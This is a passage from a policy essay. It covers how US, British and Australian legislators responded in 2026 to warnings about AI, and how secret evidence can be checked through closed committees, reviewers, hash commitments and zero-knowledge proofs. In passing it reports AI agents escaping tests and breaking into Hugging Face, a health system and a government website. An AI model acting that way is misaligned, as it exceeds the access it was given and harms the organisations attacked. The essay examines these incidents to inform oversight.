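Congress would have had little time to act even if its members had agreed. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on data centres but not on a broader AI bill. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Johnson favoured a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of a bill under discussion in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that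 the bill would let the industry police itself.

President Trump's position changed several times. In August he complained that legislators wanted to regulate the industry "out of business" (The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*). On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He announced a task force on superintelligence on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. No new evidence obviously explains the changes. At least some of the statements are compatible, since a president can accept a few guardrails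 and still oppose strict rules.

Amodei's November proposals for AI laws included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Trump adviser David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

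The charge is plausible up to a point, because a company of Anthropic's size could afford audits more easily than a start-up could. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an odd request if the only aim were commercial advantage. A bad motive would be a reason to discount Amodei's private evidence and examine the details of his plan closely. It would not affect the evidence from Hugging Face, which had been attacked whatever Amodei's motives were.

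### Whether details moved legislators more than authority

Details of the incidents were enough to start formal questioning. Ogles and Ramirez, Casar's group and Onwurah had all written before Coxon resigned. Blumenthal's letter is dated the day after Coxon's post but does not mention it. CyberScoop reported that Hawley cited the break-in and the researchers' warnings, and told OpenAI he would investigate both.

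Legislators also responded differently to the two kinds of evidence. After the break-in, they asked for logs, dates and counts, and anyone could see which ones OpenAI failed to supply. After the researchers' warnings, they proposed a special session, a pause or a ban. The warnings seem to have drawn more attention than the incidents but led to fewer questions that a company had to answer.

The researchers spoke less than two weeks after OpenAI published its account of the break-in, so legislators who reacted to Coxon had usually just heard about the agents too. Fortune (2026) counted at least five prominent safety resignations or mass statements from AI companies since 2023. If authority were enough on its own, the earlier ones might have caused similar alarm. The break-in may have made Coxon easier to believe, but he also got far more publicity, and a senior colleague who still worked at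 Anthropic had backed him, so it is unclear from the record how much the break-in mattered.

The election makes the reaction harder to interpret. Members could call for urgent action in September knowing they would probably not have to vote on it before November. Democrats, who were in the minority, could promise to act in 2027 and blame Republicans for the delay. Casar led the letters about the incidents and also sponsored the bill to pause AI, so even his conduct does not show which kind of evidence mattered more to him.

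Before the incidents, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, briefed more than 70 British lawmakers. In a 2025 account of the briefings, it reported that few of them were well informed about AI risk. ControlAI could not yet cite the Hugging Face or Medicare cases, so any support it won came from arguments and expert opinion. But this is an advocate's account of its own work, and lawmakers who agree to such a meeting are probably more receptive than those who don't.

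Australia seems to offer the best evidence that details persuade policymakers, since a small breach with minor consequences led to plans for a regulator, but the breach was not the only influence. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) described possible AI laws from 2027, and Information Age wrote that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for legislation, which suggests that ministers already wanted some. Albanese also announced the breach just after Altman and other AI executives had asked the United Nations to regulate their industry. The agent had also broken into his own government's website, whereas the members of Congress were asking about an attack on a private company.

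## Ways to check evidence that stays secret

Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could have partly satisfied him by showing those details privately to a Senate committee or to an expert he trusted. It could also have published a code that would let him confirm later that nobody had altered the hidden text. Each of these methods can catch only some mistakes or lies.

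### Closed legislative scrutiny

Both houses of the US Congress have intelligence committees, whose members can read classified documents and question agency chiefs in closed hearings. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has a similar role. The Official Secrets Act binds its members, and the prime minister can make them leave sensitive passages out of their published reports.

A legislative committee with access to secret evidence can check whether a document exists and supports what officials have said about it. Its members can also ask simple questions, as Senator Bob Graham did about Iraq. They come from rival parties, so a conclusion they share is better evidence than one from a single party. But few of them are scientists, and they mostly see what the agencies bring them.

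Committee members often cannot explain their conclusions because the reasons are secret. Richard Durbin, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee before the Iraq war, told the Senate in 2007 that the public had not been hearing what the committee heard, but that he had been sworn to secrecy. In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would alarm Americans, but they could not say how. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the bulk collection of phone records. A committee could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which facts it may publish, such as how many tests it saw and how many members disagreed.

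Companies hold much of the secret evidence about AI, and ordinary committees have to get it from them. A British select committee can take evidence in private. It can also summon anyone in the UK except ministers, MPs and peers, as Hannah White explains for the Institute for Government. But the Commons last fined someone for contempt in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and she doubts it would seriously consider either today. A summons works mainly through embarrassment. Rupert and James Murdoch agreed to answer questions about phone hacking only after they were summoned.

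Committees have even less power over people abroad. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* describes a British public inquiry whose chair concluded that he had "no adequate means" of compelling a witness living in Australia. Liam Byrne's committee invited Anthropic and three other companies to its October hearing instead of summoning them. It could presumably summon Anthropic's British head, Pip White, but that would not help if only staff in the United States hold the full METR report.

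In 2018 another Commons committee got around this problem by ordering an American software executive who was visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents. It then published many of them, although a California court had sealed them. The committee had never promised to keep the documents secret, but the case still gives Anthropic some reason to hesitate before providing the confidential copy that Byrne requested in his letter to Pip White.

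Congress is better placed because it can subpoena American companies and ask the courts to enforce the subpoena. Issuing a subpoena normally requires the support of a committee's chair or a majority of its members, so Greg Casar, a Democrat in a Republican-controlled House, could only write letters.

### Independent reviewers

An expert reviewer can judge whether a test was any good, which most legislators can't. How far legislators can trust the verdict depends on who chose and paid the reviewer, what they could see, and whether they could publish a disagreement.

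Developers often choose who reviews their evidence, as Anthropic did when it hired security firms to check its models' findings and when it left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1. A legislature could instead nominate the reviewer and let the developer object only on security grounds. Publishing the number of objections would show whether the developer was rejecting reviewers until it got a friendly one. A fixed fee, paid in advance from a fund that all developers contribute to, would give the reviewer little reason to please any one of them.

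Reviewers should also be able to list what they asked to see and did not get. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted its report, which is a good minimum. A reviewer who disagrees with the developer needs the right to publish that conclusion even when the supporting evidence must stay secret.

Two reviewers with opposite expectations can be much more useful than two who think alike. Suppose a reviewer who is already worried about AI would endorse 95% of true warnings and 40% of false alarms, while a sceptic would endorse 60% of true warnings and 3% of false alarms. If a legislator initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, the worried reviewer's endorsement would raise that to 11%, and the sceptic's would raise it to 51%. If both endorsed the warning after working separately, it would rise to 71%.

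A refusal to endorse the claim is more informative from the worried reviewer than from the sceptic. If the worried reviewer saw the evidence and refused, the legislator's estimate of the probability that the claim is true would fall from 5% to about 0.4%. The sceptic's refusal would lower it only to about 2%, because the sceptic also refuses to endorse many claims about real dangers.

Heidy Khlaaf would be a natural choice of sceptic to review secret evidence for a claim about hacking, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley might be one for a claim about biological weapons. Both have explained publicly why they doubt such claims, so readers would notice if the evidence changed their minds. A sceptic whose reputation depends on never conceding would be no use, so before seeing the evidence, both reviewers could write down which results would persuade them.

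### Hash commitments

A hash function is a program that turns any document into a short code. In an example on the website Kalzumeus, the code for the sentence "This is what a hash looks like." begins 9ca61274, but removing the full stop changes the beginning to 19e38c49. With a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the document, or to find two documents with the same code.

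A developer with a secret result can use this as follows:

1. It writes the result down and adds a long random string.
2. It puts the document and the string through the hash function together, and publishes only the code.
3. When the need for secrecy has passed, it releases the document and the string.
4. Anyone can put them through the same function. If the new code matches the published one, the developer had exactly this text when it published the code.

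The random string, which Chainlink's *Commitment Scheme* calls a nonce, prevents guessing. Suppose a developer wanted to commit to a redacted number between 1.00 and 3.00, such as how much faster its research had become. There are only 201 such numbers with two decimal places, so a competitor could quickly hash them all and find the match. A long random string creates far too many combinations to try.

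Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws lists one such hash for each finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hidden document names the project and describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how severe it seems. The page doesn't mention a random string in the documents, but a long technical description would be hard to guess even without one.

The hashes do not show that any of the flaws are real. When Carlini and colleagues published the first ones in April, they acknowledged that the hidden files "could be empty". A developer could also publish the hash of a sincere but mistaken report, and the hash would still match when the report was released.

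The commitment dates on Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so an outsider who wants proof of the date should save a copy of the ledger.

A speaker can also cheat by committing to several contradictory predictions and later opening only the one that came true. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash from its ledger, so readers can count the unopened ones. By Patrick Garrity's count, Anthropic had marked more than a quarter of the entries as duplicates or withdrawn by November. If Anthropic marks an entry this way before revealing the flaw, the public sees only the hash and a date, and has to trust the company about the reason.

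Outsiders learn much more when Anthropic opens an entry than they can from its hash alone. The security company VulnCheck compared the opened entries with other public records and found several flaws that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers or other researchers may have found those flaws first.

A hash could also help verify a document that only a few people will read. If METR published a hash of its full November report, Byrne's committee could check that any confidential copy it received from Anthropic matched METR's original.

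### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. He becomes sure that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

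Mathematicians have extended the idea to computer programs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Its owner can prove that the program ran correctly and produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In March 2026, Google used such a proof to vouch for a dangerous discovery. Its researchers had designed two quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. No existing quantum computer is large enough to run them, but the researchers estimated that one with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic components, could do so in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were about 20 times as high.

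In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explained that they withheld the circuits because attackers might use them. But they also said that an unsupported estimate could look unscientific and cause needless panic. Babbush and Neven (2026) reported in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had also consulted the US government.

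The researchers wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, counts its operations and tests it on about 9,000 random inputs. They then proved that their circuit, fixed by a published hash, passed. The program derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not simply choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing.

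The proof covers the size of the circuit and whether it does the main calculation correctly on most inputs, but not the estimate of 500,000 qubits. That estimate also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which experts have to judge in the usual way.

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits, a security company, published a forged proof of an even better circuit, and it passed Google's check. Its researcher had found bugs in Google's program that made it miscount operations and accept steps that no quantum computer could perform. The bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, and Google fixed them. As Trail of Bits put it, such proofs only move trust, in this case from scientists to software. The company found the bugs only because Google had published the program, so a secret checking program would have been less trustworthy.

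The secret didn't last either. On 1 June a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, published circuits that needed similar resources, having worked out the main ideas from Google's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, who had designed the circuits for Google, wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he now thought the proofs had been a mistake. He argued that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because they know it exists, and lets criminals know whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." The first two objections would also apply to an AI developer that proved it had a much faster way of doing research.

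Google could use this method because a program can check whether a circuit adds correctly. But to find out whether a model would help a terrorist, researchers have to study people, as they did in the bioweapons trials. A proof about a calculation cannot show that the researchers chose the right people or tasks.

In principle, a developer could prove that its model achieved a certain score on a secret test, though this would not show that the test measured anything dangerous. The proof could use something similar to FlashProve, a system for proving that an answer came from a particular model that the developer has committed to. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) described FlashProve in November. The system has a high overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for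 MoE models*.

### Harmless stand-ins and delay

Researchers can sometimes publish a test of a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, as Hong and colleagues did in a laboratory trial with a harmless virus. Anyone with enough money could repeat the trial, so readers don't have to trust the researchers about the result, though they still have to trust someone's judgement that the two tasks are similar enough.

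A stand-in can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Carlini and colleagues used old, patched software flaws in place of the new ones they could not discuss. They found that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions for attacking the old flaws, so it may have succeeded partly from memory. A harmless laboratory task could instead make a model look less dangerous, if the real task involves problems the model is unusually good at solving. Testers with access to both the secret task and the harmless one could run several models on each and publish whether the models ranked in the same order.

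Aggregate results, such as error rates, also reveal little that an attacker could use. But the reader has to trust whoever did the counting, who can make honest mistakes. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, including the number of flaws it had reported to maintainers, mainly because it had counted many flaws twice.

Dated predictions let a speaker build a track record without showing any evidence. Suppose people with good secret evidence get 80% of a certain kind of prediction right, and people who are guessing get 50%. Five correct predictions out of five would be about 10 times as likely from someone with good evidence as from someone guessing. The predictions have to be about separate events, and the speaker must not be able to leave out the failed ones. METR's redacted projections of future models would suit this method well. If Anthropic agreed, METR could publish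 a hash of the projections now and the projections themselves once those models were out.

Some evidence can be published after a delay. Trail of Bits says the usual practice with software flaws is to publish the details about 30 days after a patch is available. Google argued for a longer delay because replacing a whole system of cryptography takes years.

A speaker who withholds evidence can commit to publishing it on a fixed date. This is easier to enforce than a promise to publish "when it is safe", which lets the speaker decide when that is. Enforcement is easier still if an outside body holds a copy and can release it without the speaker's agreement. Knowing that the evidence will come out may also discourage the speaker from exaggerating now. But legislators who have to vote before the date still can't see the evidence.

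### One secret result, checked in different ways

Suppose a developer tells a sceptical legislator that its model scored twice as high as human experts on a secret test of weapons knowledge. The legislator initially sees a 5% chance that the model would greatly help an attacker. As in the earlier example of an interested speaker, developers make such a claim in 90 of 100 cases where the danger is real and in 60 of 100 where it isn't.

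Suppose also that the developer misreported the score in 10 of those 60 false alarms. In another 20 it ran many tests and mentioned only the most alarming. In the remaining 30 it was honest, but the test asked about things that would not help anyone build a weapon. All these numbers are invented, including the guesses about how many claims would pass each check:

| What the legislator gets | Real dangers that pass, out of 90 | False alarms that pass, out of 60 | Belief, starting from 5% | What the legislator still has to trust |
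|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | 90 | 60 | 7% | Everything |
| A hash of the result, not yet opened | 90 | 60 | 7% | Everything except that the text will stay the same |
| A zero-knowledge proof of the score | 90 | 50 | 9% | The choice and quality of the test, and the checking software |
| A closed briefing, with questions about how many tests there were | 90 | 40 | 11% | The developer's documents, and the quality of the test |
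| A harmless version of the test that outsiders have repeated | 75 | 15 | 21% | The similarity between the two tests |
| A known sceptic's endorsement after full access | 60 | 5 | 39% | The sceptic, and that the access really was full |

The hash does not yet help the legislator. It would help if the developer published a hash of its complete list of tests before running any of them, then revealed the list afterwards. The legislator could then see whether the developer was reporting one alarming result out of 50.

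The zero-knowledge proof does little here because misreported scores cause only 10 of the 60 false alarms. If they caused 50, the proof would leave only 10 false alarms and raise the legislator's belief to 32%. So the best check depends partly on what the legislator suspects. A proof is useful against a developer that might lie about a score. But the investigators of the Iraq intelligence mostly found sincere mistakes, which a sceptic with full access is more likely to catch.
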